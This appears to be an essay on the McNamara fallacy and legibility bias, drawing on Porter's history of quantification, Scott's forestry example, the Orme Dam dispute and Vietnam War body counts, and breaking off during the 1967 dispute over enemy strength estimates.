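# Legibility bias in organizations: the McNamara fallacy and trust in numbers

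## The fallacy and what would show that an organization commits it

The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, who managed through statistics, first as an executive and briefly president of Ford and then, from 1961, as US Secretary of Defense. In 1971 Daniel Yankelovich, an American market and opinion researcher, described the mistake in four steps. First, a manager measures what is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine. Second, the manager disregards whatever can't easily be measured, or gives it an arbitrary number. Third, the manager presumes that whatever was left out can't matter much. Fourth, the manager concludes that it doesn't exist, which Yankelovich likened to suicide.

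Most people learn of the fallacy from accounts of the Vietnam War, in which American commanders counted enemy dead to measure progress. The same complaint comes up wherever a figure conflicts with an experienced person's unease. A loan officer may distrust a borrower whose accounts look fine, for example, and in 2025 some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off although it had scored well. Do organizations in that position really give the figure too much weight, or do people who lost an argument just remember it that way?

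Yankelovich's steps include both conduct and beliefs. An outsider can check an organization's files for what was left out, but the files seldom record whether anyone presumed it didn't matter. A manager may know that morale matters and still leave it out of the report because the form has no column for it. Yankelovich allowed for this in the one-sentence definition reproduced in Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes*, where he said that people measure only the easy parts of a problem either because they find the other parts difficult to measure or because they assume those parts are unimportant or unreal.

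### Where the name came from

Sources disagree about where Yankelovich first published the steps. Today in Science History cites "Interpreting the New Life Styles", an article on page 26 of the trade magazine *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credits almost the same words to *Corporate Priorities*, a 1972 Yankelovich study. The article is the more likely source because it came first. It was based on a speech, "The New Odds", that he gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. Two other documents are consistent with that occasion. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, mention a talk he gave to the club, though they cite it for figures on the public's falling confidence in business. An archive record lists Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, as a speaker to the same club on the same day. Neither document mentions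 the fallacy, so they support only the setting. The 1971 and 1972 wordings differ by a few words, so Yankelovich may have reused his own passage, or somebody may have copied it loosely.

The example behind the name comes from McNamara's time at Ford, before Vietnam. *The McNamara Fallacy*, a newsletter essay by Jono that draws on the 1971 article, recounts that Yankelovich presented Ford with research on small cars. Some of it was demographic and quantitative, and some concerned what small cars meant to people. In this account, as Ford assessed the research, it kept the numbers and dropped the findings about meaning, although the numbers were less significant. Yankelovich was hardly a neutral witness, since the discarded findings were his. The account also doesn't include what Ford went on to decide or whether the missing material would have improved the decision, so it shows neglect without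 establishing that the neglect was a mistake.

Charles Handy, an Irish writer on management, brought the phrase to a wide audience in his book *The Empty Raincoat*. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, dates the book to 1984 in the text but correctly to 1994 in the reference list. *Leaning into the Future*, a strategy+business review of a different management book, also gives 1994 and explains that the publishers retitled Handy's book for American readers. A library record dates the American edition, *The age of paradox*, to the same year. The name therefore appeared in a general business book more than two decades after it was used at a marketing conference.

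The fallacy's meaning has shifted a little since Yankelovich, whose complaint was about what gets left out. O'Mahony (2017), writing about hospital mortality data and targets in Britain's National Health Service, defines it as over-reliance on metrics. Kelleher extends it to any case in which people pass off an unimportant measurement as a valid stand-in for something important. That is closer to what researchers now call surrogation, treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for.

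### Legibility bias

"Fallacy" suggests a slip in one person's reasoning. To study whether organizations regularly make the same mistake, it helps to name the property that gives some evidence its advantage. The political scientist James Scott's term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is legibility, meaning how easily a distant official can read, compare and record something. A field with surveyed borders and a registered owner is more legible to a tax office than a custom about who may graze animals where, even if everyone in the village knows the custom.

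Economists who study lending make a similar distinction between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a borrower's income and debts, can be expressed in numbers and keeps its meaning when one person passes it to another. Soft information, such as a loan officer's sense that the borrower is honest, consists of impressions and judgments that depend on who formed them, and it loses meaning when passed on. An impression remains soft even when someone gives it a number, the kind of arbitrary value that Yankelovich complained of. If the officer scores the borrower's honesty at seven out of ten, a reader at head office still needs to know the officer to understand what the seven means.

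Legibility bias means giving countable evidence more weight than its bearing on the outcome warrants. In a simple case, the warranted weight can be calculated. Suppose a decider has two estimates of the same quantity, a count and an experienced person's judgment. Neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error weights each estimate in proportion to one divided by its error variance. If the variance is 1 for the count and 4 for the judgment, the count should get 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 percent of the weight. Giving the count four times as much weight as the judgment is therefore not biased, but ignoring the judgment is, and it raises the expected squared error from 0.8 to 1. If both estimates had a variance of 1, ignoring the judgment would double the error, from 0.5 to 1.

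So even a strong preference for numbers is not in itself a bias. It is the right policy when the numbers are more accurate than an experienced person's judgment, or when the judgment adds little because that person formed it from the same numbers. Soft evidence also has practical drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of programmers who rate one another. Peer ratings won't reward fast, sloppy work, which is an advantage over counting output. But people can flatter their raters or pretend to be busy, the rating takes time away from work, and those who find it unfair may start to fight, especially where one person's gain is another's loss. An organization that has had these problems may knowingly choose a crude count despite its flaws.

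### Why it is not Goodhart's law

Discussions of the fallacy often conflate it with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a measure that tracks a goal becomes less reliable once an organization attaches rewards or penalties to it, because people find ways to move the measure without serving the goal. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes this at a company it calls Beta Corp, where employees whose scores on a system called TechMetric fell too low risked losing promotions and faced remedial training. Workers secretly gamed the scores. Managers praised the improvement and told colleagues with low scores to get advice from some of the workers who gamed them most.

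Legibility bias concerns how much weight a decision-maker gives a measure, while Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the measure itself, so the bias can be present even when nobody is gaming the measure. For example, car buyers had no reason to fake the demographic figures in Yankelovich's research, but Ford could still have given those figures too much weight. Conversely, a manager who knows that staff are gaming a score and discounts it has a Goodhart problem but no legibility bias. The two problems do reinforce each other. Under Campbell's law, which Jono cites, the pressure to corrupt a metric grows with its importance for real decisions, so an organization that gives a number too much weight also gives its staff more reason to corrupt it.

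### Two tests

What would count as showing the bias, as opposed to alleging it? Two results would, and they are different enough to need names.

The format test presents the same information in different formats. Suppose a firm must choose between an applicant with better technical skills and one who works better with other people. A researcher randomly assigns some managers to see technical skill as a number and teamwork in words, and shows other managers the reverse. If choices shift toward whichever applicant is stronger on the numbered quality, the format is affecting the decision, because the applicants are the same in both groups. The words and numbers must be equally precise, since "quite good" is vaguer than "87 out of 100" and a manager can sensibly give less weight to a vaguer statement. Even a clean result shows only that the choices are inconsistent, not which group chose better.

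The outcome test is whether the neglected judgment would have improved the decision. It requires judgments that people recorded before they knew the outcome, including warnings that proved wrong. Suppose experienced staff object to 20 of 100 product launches, and two launches fail, both among those 20. An inquiry into the two failures will find that staff warned of both, which looks damning, but heeding every warning would also have stopped 18 sound launches. If stopping a launch reliably prevents the failure, the warnings were worth heeding only if a failure does more than nine times as much harm as a needless stop. That is surely true for a crewed spacecraft but probably not for a website redesign.

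An organization can pass one test and fail the other. Format may sway choices when little is at stake, and managers may ignore a sound judgment for reasons unrelated to numbers, such as the low rank of the person who offered it or the consequences of missing a deadline. A case in which the experts were right and nobody listened therefore shows legibility bias only if the same warning would have carried more weight as a figure.

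### Four explanations

If the bias exists, one possible cause is that numbers are easier to compare. Jono first came across the fallacy in an article about bicycles, where weight tends to dominate the discussion because it is easy to compare. Reliability and handling matter too, but they are harder to measure, report and compare. Sociologists call expressing different qualities on a common scale "commensuration", and qualities that have been expressed this way have an advantage over those that haven't. If this explanation is right, even a person deciding alone, with no boss or audience, should show the bias, and it should shrink when all the qualities appear in the same format.

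In an organization, the person who notices something is rarely the person who decides, and numbers are easier to pass up the hierarchy than explanations. A salesman who can tell that his customers have soured on a product may spend half an hour explaining it to his manager. The manager gives it a sentence in a monthly summary, and the summary's reader cuts that sentence, while the sales figure reaches the top unchanged. The organization can then be biased even though nobody in it is, because the final decider may correctly weigh all the information they receive. If so, the bias should grow with hierarchical distance, the number of levels between the person who gathers information and the person who decides, and it should shrink when the decider goes to look in person.

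The decider may also believe the judgment but follow the number anyway, because a number is easier to defend to outsiders. Someone who expects questions from a court, a legislature or the press can point to a score and a threshold. A reviewer's opinion is harder to defend, even when it comes from the most experienced reviewer. The historian Theodore Porter uses the term mechanical objectivity for following fixed rules so that the result does not depend on who applies them, and he ties its appeal to distrust from outside. If he is right, officials whom outsiders distrust and scrutinize should show more of the bias than officials they trust. Following the number can be rational for the official even when it harms the organization.

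Rewards are the remaining candidate explanation, since organizations more often tie them to things they can count. The unit managers in *The Ambiguous Impact of Performance Measurement on Service Quality* faced indicators for the budget, staffing, employer policy and compliance with procedures. They largely agreed on what counted most, and one manager gave the budget all ten of the top ten places. They wanted more measurement, but could not work out how to quantify the things they thought important. The incentive does not have to be money. At Beta Corp., salaries and bonuses depended on sales results rather than TechMetric, yet the threat of retraining and lost promotions was enough to keep everyone's attention on TechMetric. If rewards explain the bias, changing them should shift attention even when the format of the information and the length of the hierarchy stay the same.

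These causes can operate together, but they need different remedies. Asking worried staff to score their worry from one to ten might help a decision-maker compare it with other evidence. It would help much less if the reader is five levels up and doesn't know what a particular person's seven means, and it would not help staff whose promotion depends on a different score.

The available kinds of evidence bear on the four unequally. Archives preserve the reasons officials gave at the time, including their fear of outside critics, but not what those officials would have decided without the numbers. Economic models can establish that judgment may be lost between people who all reason well, and under which conditions, but not how often this happens. Experiments can run the format test properly and are strongest on ease of comparison, though their participants usually have no hierarchy above them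 and little to lose. Field data such as loan records connect real decisions with distance and later results, which makes the outcome test possible, but banks do not assign borrowers and branches at random. Case reports give the most detail on who warned whom and in what terms. Investigators mostly write them after something has gone wrong, so they usually miss warnings of trouble that never came.

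## Why officials came to rely on numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that officials adopt fixed quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their discretion and can act on that distrust. Reliance on such rules is therefore a mark of weak authority, since trusted experts can decide by judgment without having to show their work. Porter gave this political pressure more weight than the usual explanation, which is that officials copied measurement from physics and chemistry because it had worked there.

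In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", not to mean true. Mechanical objectivity is objective only in this sense, so its results can still be wrong. If a regulator's formula leaves out a risk, every clerk who applies the formula will miss that risk too.

People who trained together and know one another's records can settle a question by judgment. A stranger can't easily tell good judgment from bias and will prefer a calculation that anyone can repeat. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" for this reason. The preface to his book, as quoted by Centemeri, describes objectivity as "a set of strategies for dealing with distance and distrust".

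The stranger's preference matters only if the stranger has some power over the expert, for instance through a court or a legislature. An expert in that position risks being accused of favoritism for any use of discretion, and so follows the rule instead. Porter defines an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, so a professional who may only report the result of a formula doesn't belong to one. He made a similar point in *The greatest number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, saying that there is power in having the authority to deviate from the rules.

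If Porter is right, a field's rules should become stricter after outsiders attack it, whether or not its measurements have improved. The history of statistics fits this prediction fairly well. Social and biological scientists adopted formal statistical inference before physicists did. Psychology adopted it largely through educational testing and parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. Parapsychologists needed any evidence of objectivity they could get. One edition of the American psychologists' publication manual told researchers to treat a significance test like an income tax return, taking what was due to them and no more.

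Porter uses distrust to explain why people bind themselves to fixed methods and stop saying what they think the numbers leave out. He doesn't claim that distrust explains every use of numbers. Accountants would use them anyway because they deal in money, and he grants that psychologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics.

### Actuaries and accountants

Nineteenth-century Britain had many life insurers that collected premiums and then failed before they could pay claims. In 1853 a parliamentary committee asked how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Actuaries from reputable companies answered that no fixed procedure could do this. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) recounts from Porter's book that they believed soundness depended on judgment and discretion, and warned that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors".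 A decade earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee that the post of government actuary would probably go to a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of setting premiums.

The warning about uniform errors is reasonable. If a hundred actuaries make independent mistakes of similar size, the mistakes largely cancel across the industry, and the average error is typically about a tenth of an individual one. A mistake in a formula that all hundred must use doesn't cancel. But the witnesses also had an interest in the answer, since a formula would have made their experience less valuable.

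The actuaries got much of what they wanted. When their journal reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, it noted with satisfaction that the recommendations matched the resolutions of the Institute of Actuaries about as closely as possible. An act of 1870 then required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances at intervals and to send the Board of Trade an abstract of the findings. The state prescribed the abstract's format but left the assessment to the actuary. The Spectator reported in 1874 that most of the 125 British companies had complied. Two Board officials had drawn up a report from the returns, and the magazine thought this report allowed an ordinary man, for the first time, to choose a life insurer intelligently.

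American accountants made nearly the same case for relying on judgment, but they lost. In the 1920s and 1930s some of the profession's leaders argued that figures alone are often misleading and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. Walter Wilcox still argued in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". Regulators feared that without standard categories investors would lose confidence in company accounts, and the accountants had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them.

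Porter also explains why auditors don't add an opinion on whether the company is sound, which investors might find more useful than the figures. Announcing that a client is near bankruptcy is awkward when its balance sheet looks good, and a favorable opinion that proves wrong exposes the auditor to lawsuits from investors. An auditor who sticks to the standard categories avoids both problems, even when the resulting accounts are legal but thoroughly misleading.

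Porter attributes the different outcomes to the two professions' standing. But the professions also worked in different countries and centuries, and American accountants had many shareholders to satisfy, so the comparison can't isolate standing as the cause.

### French state engineers

French state engineers calculated a great deal and, in Porter's reading, kept the freedom to use their own judgment. They belonged to the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which was responsible for roads and bridges, and most had trained at the state's elite technical schools. According to *The engineer as judge*, by the end of the eighteenth century they were presenting themselves as impartial judges of the public interest.

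Their economics was more advanced than anything American engineers used a century later. In 1844 Jules Dupuit, a member of the corps, published a method for measuring the usefulness of public works. Suppose three travelers would pay at most 5, 3 and 1 francs to cross a bridge with a 1-franc toll. The toll brings in 3 francs, but the crossing is worth 9 francs to the travelers. Economists now call the 6-franc difference consumer surplus. It doesn't appear in any accounts, so somebody has to estimate what people would have been willing to pay, and the French engineers had enough standing for others to accept their estimates.

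In this setting a calculation could inform the corps's decision without settling it, since few people could force the engineers to follow it. Frédéric Le Play, a French social researcher, argued in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because its rulers had grown up learning to govern. In his own day people without practical experience could rise to high office, and he saw statistics as a poor but useful substitute for the understanding they lacked.

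However, Surfing Complexity describes the French engineers, like their American counterparts, as facing too much political pressure to rely on judgment alone, at least when choosing which railways the state should fund. Porter's contrast between the two groups is therefore one of degree.

### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers at first had much of the same freedom. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, so it had little need to standardize its methods. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, and they seldom asked hard questions about its arithmetic.

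In 1936 Congress began requiring a finding that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could be authorized, and within a few years it set similar conditions for navigation and irrigation. It also greatly increased spending on water projects, which gave opponents more reason to fight them. Electric utilities objected to public dams that generated power, and railroads objected to canals that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to the hearings. The utilities argued that the Army Corps of Engineers had exaggerated the benefits of electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Other critics made the Corps explain how it had sampled shippers, how much freight it expected, how much cheaper a canal would be than the alternatives, and what interest rate it had assumed.

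The interest rate alone can decide whether a project passes. Suppose a dam costs $100 million now and yields $5 million a year indefinitely. The present value of that yield is $5 million divided by the interest rate. At 4 percent, it is $125 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.25 and Congress can authorize the dam. At 6 percent, it is about $83 million, so the ratio is 0.83 and Congress cannot authorize it. The opponents won few of these disputes, but their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

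Other agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Corps handled flood control and navigation, while the Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry western states. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive, written for this dispute, would have assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control accounted for more of the benefits. But the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

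Afterwards, uniform methods looked like the only way to prevent another such fight. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the writing of these methods, and the agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) presents cost-benefit analysis as a practical program that engineers began and economists joined later.

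The timing supports Porter, although cause and effect ran in both directions. Congress adopted the standard before the bitterest disputes, which began around 1940, and opponents then used the standard to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps had to respond by spelling out its methods, which gave critics more to attack. Porter describes the same cycle in tax law, where authorities publish a rule, accountants find the loopholes and the authorities publish more rules. The growth in spending could instead explain at least part of the change, because an agency with many more projects to compare might want uniform figures even if everybody trusted it.

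The rules also left officials more discretion than their form suggests. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the Corps as an agency that had to look scientifically impartial while respecting the customs of Congress. Officials could still argue over what to count as a benefit and how to classify a cost, and their assessments shifted with the politics.

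### A forest that foresters changed to fit the record

James Scott's main example in *Seeing Like a State* is of officials who changed the land itself to make it easier to describe. According to a summary by the study guide publisher SuperSummary, the governments of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony valued their forests for timber revenue, and from about 1765 foresters developed standard methods of taking inventory. These methods worked badly in old mixed forests, because trees of different species, ages and shapes yield very different amounts of wood. So the foresters cleared the underbrush and planted a single species in straight rows, which meant that a count of the trees gave a fair estimate of the timber.

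Yields rose at first, and German forestry became the standard elsewhere. But after the second rotation (the decades from planting to felling), the soil's nutrient cycle broke down and yields fell by 20 to 30 percent.

This could happen without anyone falsifying a figure. The counts became more accurate as the forest became simpler, so an official at a distance would have seen better records and, for a long time, better harvests. The foresters had left the soil out of the inventory because it wasn't timber, even though the timber depended on it.

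Scott writes that state agents have no interest in describing an entire social reality, "nor should they" (quoted in reading-group notes by michaelpace). *High modernism and expert knowledge* (Understanding Society, 2010) interprets him as an opponent of authoritarian planning rather than of science. On this interpretation, a simplified record is most dangerous when a state is confident in a comprehensive theory and can impose it on people without listening to them.

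If the state wanted only revenue, the foresters may not have chosen badly. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, losing 30 percent of a harvest a century from now is equivalent to losing about 1.6 percent of a harvest today, and the early gains may have been worth more than that. The case against the foresters is stronger if one includes the villagers who had grazed animals and gathered firewood in the old forest. Their losses were immediate, and the timber inventory had no category for them.

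### Commensuration and the Orme Dam

A natural remedy would be to put a value on the villagers' losses and add it to the calculation, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens would call commensuration. Espeland's study of a proposed dam in Arizona is about people who objected to commensuration itself.

For more than forty years the Bureau of Reclamation, the Corps's old rival, planned to build the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a small Yavapai community. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, Espeland (1994) drew on archives, interviews and fieldwork on the reservation and in the Bureau, where she worked for a year as a social analyst on the official investigation.

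The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, required the Bureau to write an environmental impact statement that described a range of alternatives, including doing nothing, predicted the consequences of each and compared them. Neither the act nor its guidelines required a common scale, but Espeland found that the duty to compare encouraged analysts to look for one. The act also required agencies to consider "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values". Researchers responded with a surge of work on how to quantify them, though they could have written more descriptions instead.

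Suppose an analyst scores each plan by multiplying its water supply, its flood protection and its effect on the Yavapai by separate weights, then adding the results. If the effect on the Yavapai has a weight of 10 and water supply a weight of 2, five units of water offset one unit of harm to the community. Raising the first weight changes that ratio, but with any finite weight, enough water would justify flooding the reservation. Many Yavapai rejected that conclusion. One teenager said, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." A more careful estimate of the land's value would not have answered this objection.

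The community also had reason to distrust official accounts. In February 1875 the government had forced about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, to walk some 200 miles to another reservation, although officials had promised that they could stay where they were forever. The agent at their destination, relying on the word of the commissioner who led the march, reported that it had gone easily and that the most serious incident was a fight, for which he gave an exact count of seven dead and ten wounded. He left out the infant deaths that the camp doctor, who went along, recorded in his journal. The doctor wrote that some 25 women gave birth on the way and that some of the babies froze to death because their mothers had neither blankets nor time to rest.

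In September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the reservation's people, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in Phoenix over three days, in temperatures that reached 110 degrees. They called it the second Trail of Tears, after the march of 1875. Tribal leaders gave the governor a handwritten bark scroll, designed to be hard for bureaucrats to file away and forget.

The Bureau never built the dam. Espeland (2002), in *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, calls the decision a great political victory for the reservation. Her book on the dispute, *The Struggle for Water*, distinguishes the Bureau's older engineers, who were committed to the dam, from younger employees who were committed to "rational choice" decision methods. McCool, who reviewed the book, credits the outcome to both the tribe and "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats", so the decision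 was not a defeat for the analysts.

The common scale that offended the Yavapai also helped to weaken the engineers who wanted to flood their land. The Bureau had been planning the dam for decades before the law required it to set out alternatives. An interest that is given no value in an analysis may in effect count for nothing. People who refuse to let others put a value on what they hold sacred run that risk, unless they can win some other way, as the Yavapai could with sympathetic television coverage.

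### When fixed rules protect people

Porter accepts that fixed rules can be worth having even when an expert might do better. In his example, a government abolishes the income tax code and lets "accountant-kings" tell each citizen what to pay. He allows that they might conceivably do a better job than the rules, but assessments would vary from place to place, and citizens would soon suspect the assessors of arbitrariness and abuse of power. A published rule limits how far an assessor can favor a friend or punish an enemy, and it gives citizens a basis for appeal.

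The same reasoning applies to the Corps, whose discretion had helped members of Congress trade projects. Requiring a ratio of benefits to costs didn't end that trade, but somebody now had to produce a figure that opponents could question. British regulators worked more privately and relied more on trust, which had its own drawbacks. Issues in Science and Technology blames government complacency for much of Britain's "mad cow" epidemic, and points out that officials hadn't even created a database of affected cattle and herds.

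Outsiders benefit from published numbers only if they can understand them. In *Escaping (from) numbers in education?*, Boden and Piattoeva (2020) argue that governing by numbers requires a public that accepts the numbers' authority, and that a highly numerate public can undermine that authority by questioning the numbers. The utilities and railroads had the staff to challenge the Corps's estimates in detail, but Porter observes that most shareholders can't understand the audited accounts companies send them. Who gains from figures may also depend on how people use them. Eyraud (2022) studied reforms to the French state's accounts and found that an accounting system can serve conflicting aims, such as showing that the state is heavily in debt or that it isn't.

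Officials who accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less favoritism are not committing the McNamara fallacy if they know what they are giving up. The Wilcox quotation and the actuaries' testimony suggest that many professionals did know. That fits the explanation that officials follow numbers because numbers are easier to defend, and it fits less well with the idea that they forget whatever they can't count.

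### How much archives can establish

Porter's cases don't show how often any of this happens. Disputes leave historians the best records, since hearings and lawsuits produce transcripts, and most of Porter's cases involve open political pressure. An agency that adopted a formula because it worked well, with nobody objecting, would leave much less to study. Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, recall that Espeland and Stevens complained in 2008 that sociologists paid little attention to quantification, and report that this has clearly changed. Later research has added many cases, but they still aren't a random sample of decisions.

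The archives are also a poor source for judging whether decisions got worse. To apply the outcome test to the Corps, a researcher would need projects on which engineers had written down their own opinion before anyone calculated a ratio. Only projects where the opinion and the ratio conflicted would be useful, and the researcher would then have to find out whether the dams that engineers favored but the ratio ruled out would have paid for themselves. Congress couldn't authorize those dams, so many of them have no results to examine.

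The files can also exaggerate how much the numbers mattered. If an engineer picked a project to please a committee chairman and then chose an interest rate that made the benefit-cost ratio exceed one, the file would contain pages of calculation and perhaps nothing about the chairman. A historian relying on that file would conclude that the agency trusted numbers too much, even though the numbers had played no part in the choice. The best evidence that the numbers did matter would be projects that the agency rejected because their ratios were too low, even though powerful people wanted them.

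## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

Records from the Vietnam War let researchers check whether an official number changed what officials did, which the files of the Corps of Engineers do not. From 1967, American advisers rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. The computer tapes of these ratings survive because lawyers subpoenaed them during a lawsuit involving IBM. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) used the tapes to estimate how much the ratings influenced bombing and what effects the bombing had.

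Gregory Daddis, an Army officer and historian, found that US Army commanders in Vietnam had many indicators but little idea which of them mattered. His *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009), a dissertation that became a book in 2011, set out to correct the best-known story about the McNamara fallacy, in which the Army counted only enemy dead to find out whether it was winning. Daddis based his account on military records.

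### The crossover point

Maps were much less useful for following progress in South Vietnam than they had been for Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944. The Americans were fighting both North Vietnamese regiments and the Viet Cong, southern insurgents who often lived among the villagers. American troops could clear an area, but the insurgents often came back when the troops left.

In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, eighteen American infantry battalions and three South Vietnamese ones, supported by 12,000 tons of air-dropped ordnance, tried to destroy a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and General William DePuy, who ran most of the operation, thought it had crippled the division. But after the first week of November the Viet Cong had refused to fight. They withdrew toward Cambodia, returned once DePuy's units had gone,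 and kept their political hold on the villages.

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk set that year's goals for General William Westmoreland, the head of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). He had to increase the population living in secure areas by 10 percent, the critical roads and railways open by 20 percent, and the destruction of enemy base areas by 30 percent. By the end of the year, he also had to be inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland ranked this last goal highest. He believed that pacification, the work of bringing villages under government control, could begin in earnest only after his troops had beaten the enemy's large units.

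Officials used the term "crossover point" for the point at which enemy losses exceeded replacements and enemy forces began to shrink. The Americans couldn't observe replacements directly, since these depended on recruiting in villages and on infiltration from the North. Losses included desertions and disabling wounds as well as deaths, and American patrols could see only some of the deaths. Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer explained, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." McNamara later gave the same reason for counting bodies. He described reaching the crossover point as one of Westmoreland's objectives, although he had helped to assign it.

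The body count followed from the strategy, since an army that plans to win by attrition has a good reason to count enemy deaths. Whether attrition could work depended partly on who controlled the amount of fighting. One Army report found that the enemy had started 88 percent of it, and a force that chooses most of its battles can also choose to fight less. For example, a force that loses 120,000 people a year and can replace only 100,000 is shrinking. If losses are proportional to fighting, cutting its fighting by a quarter reduces its losses to 90,000, and it can grow again.

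### How a patrol's count became a statistic

MACV's rules in 1966 required a body for a confirmed kill. The body had to be that of a male "of fighting age" or of anyone else "known to have carried arms". On one reading, a patrol could count any dead man of fighting age, armed or not. Patrols could not report probable kills, and observers in aircraft had to meet the same standard as soldiers on the ground.

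The rules for counting bodies were hard to apply in a jungle. Soldiers rarely marked the corpses they had counted, so two platoons crossing the same ground could each report the same six bodies, and their battalion could record twelve dead. After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division's official synopsis listed 199 enemy killed and estimated another 300 from the air. Senior officials had a chance to learn of the problem during the war. Daddis's source for the rules and their weaknesses is a memorandum that Victor Heyman sent to Paul Nitze, McNamara's deputy, in December 1967.

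Officers also had reasons to report high numbers. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest called "Best of the Pack", in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured crew-served weapon and 200 for a captured radio, and lost 500 for each American killed. Fifty possible bodies therefore offset one American death. A platoon leader couldn't easily invent a radio or hide an American death, but he could claim a possible body without producing one. MACV's own rules excluded such claims. But Frederick Weyand, one of the division's commanders, said he didn't know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet.

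An officer's career could depend on the body count. Douglas Kinnard, a general who later surveyed his fellow generals about the war, once overheard a colonel explain a body count by saying that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The colonel's superior answered, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." The exchange appears in Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

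McNamara's analysts understood these incentives. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith wrote in 1971 that "padded claims kept everyone happy". Overstating enemy losses brought no penalty, but a low figure could lead to sharp questions about why so many Americans had died for so little. A higher count could therefore mean more enemy dead or just more padding, the problem Goodhart's law describes.

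The incentives may also have led to civilian deaths. Dell and Querubin cite a 1970 internal report in which the Army's general counsel considered whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules meant to protect civilians. The general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation.

### Kinnard's survey of generals

Kinnard had been chief of operations analysis at MACV in 1966–67, so he knew its statistics firsthand. In 1974, by then a political scientist, he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. According to Jones (2026), 64 percent, or about 111, completed it anonymously. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy with American deaths, a "misleading device to estimate progress."

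The generals' written comments were harsher. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes several. One general wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

About 62 generals didn't reply, so the share of the whole group who thought the counts were often inflated could be anywhere from about 39 percent, if all the nonrespondents trusted the counts, to about 75 percent, if none did. Even 39 percent is a large share of generals to reject a prominent measure of their own war. But they answered after American combat troops had left Vietnam, when they risked little by blaming the statistics. The survey is good evidence that many commanders knew the counts were unreliable, but not that they objected at the time.

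The generals were also divided over the strategy that the counts served. Thirty-eight percent said that search and destroy, the tactic of hunting enemy units in the countryside, was sound, 26 percent said that it was sound at first but not later, and 32 percent said that it was not sound. Even if headquarters had given more weight to experienced officers, it would still have had to decide which ones to believe.

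### The dispute over enemy strength

The body count covered losses, but MACV also needed to know how large the enemy force was. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, noticed that the official figures were hard to reconcile. In a CBS broadcast whose transcript the CIA has released, he recalled that the enemy seemed to suffer perhaps 150,000 casualties and 100,000 desertions a year, from a force officially numbering about 280,000. At that rate, the force would have had to replace 89 percent of its people every year to stay the same size. Either the reported losses were too high, the enemy was recruiting at an extraordinary rate, or the force was much larger than MACV thought.

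Adams concluded that there were more Viet Cong irregulars than MACV counted. A captured document listed 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province alone. In a draft paper of September 1966, he suggested that MACV should at least double its figure for irregulars, according to a memorandum of his that the CIA has released.

The CIA and MACV argued over enemy numbers at three conferences in 1967. Blood's *Intelligence Drama Three Act Tragedy* places them in Honolulu in February, Langley in August and Saigon in September. According to Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, by September the CIA's representatives thought there could be as many as 430,000 guerrillas, irregulars and political cadres, while MACV's intelligence center would accept no more than 300,000.

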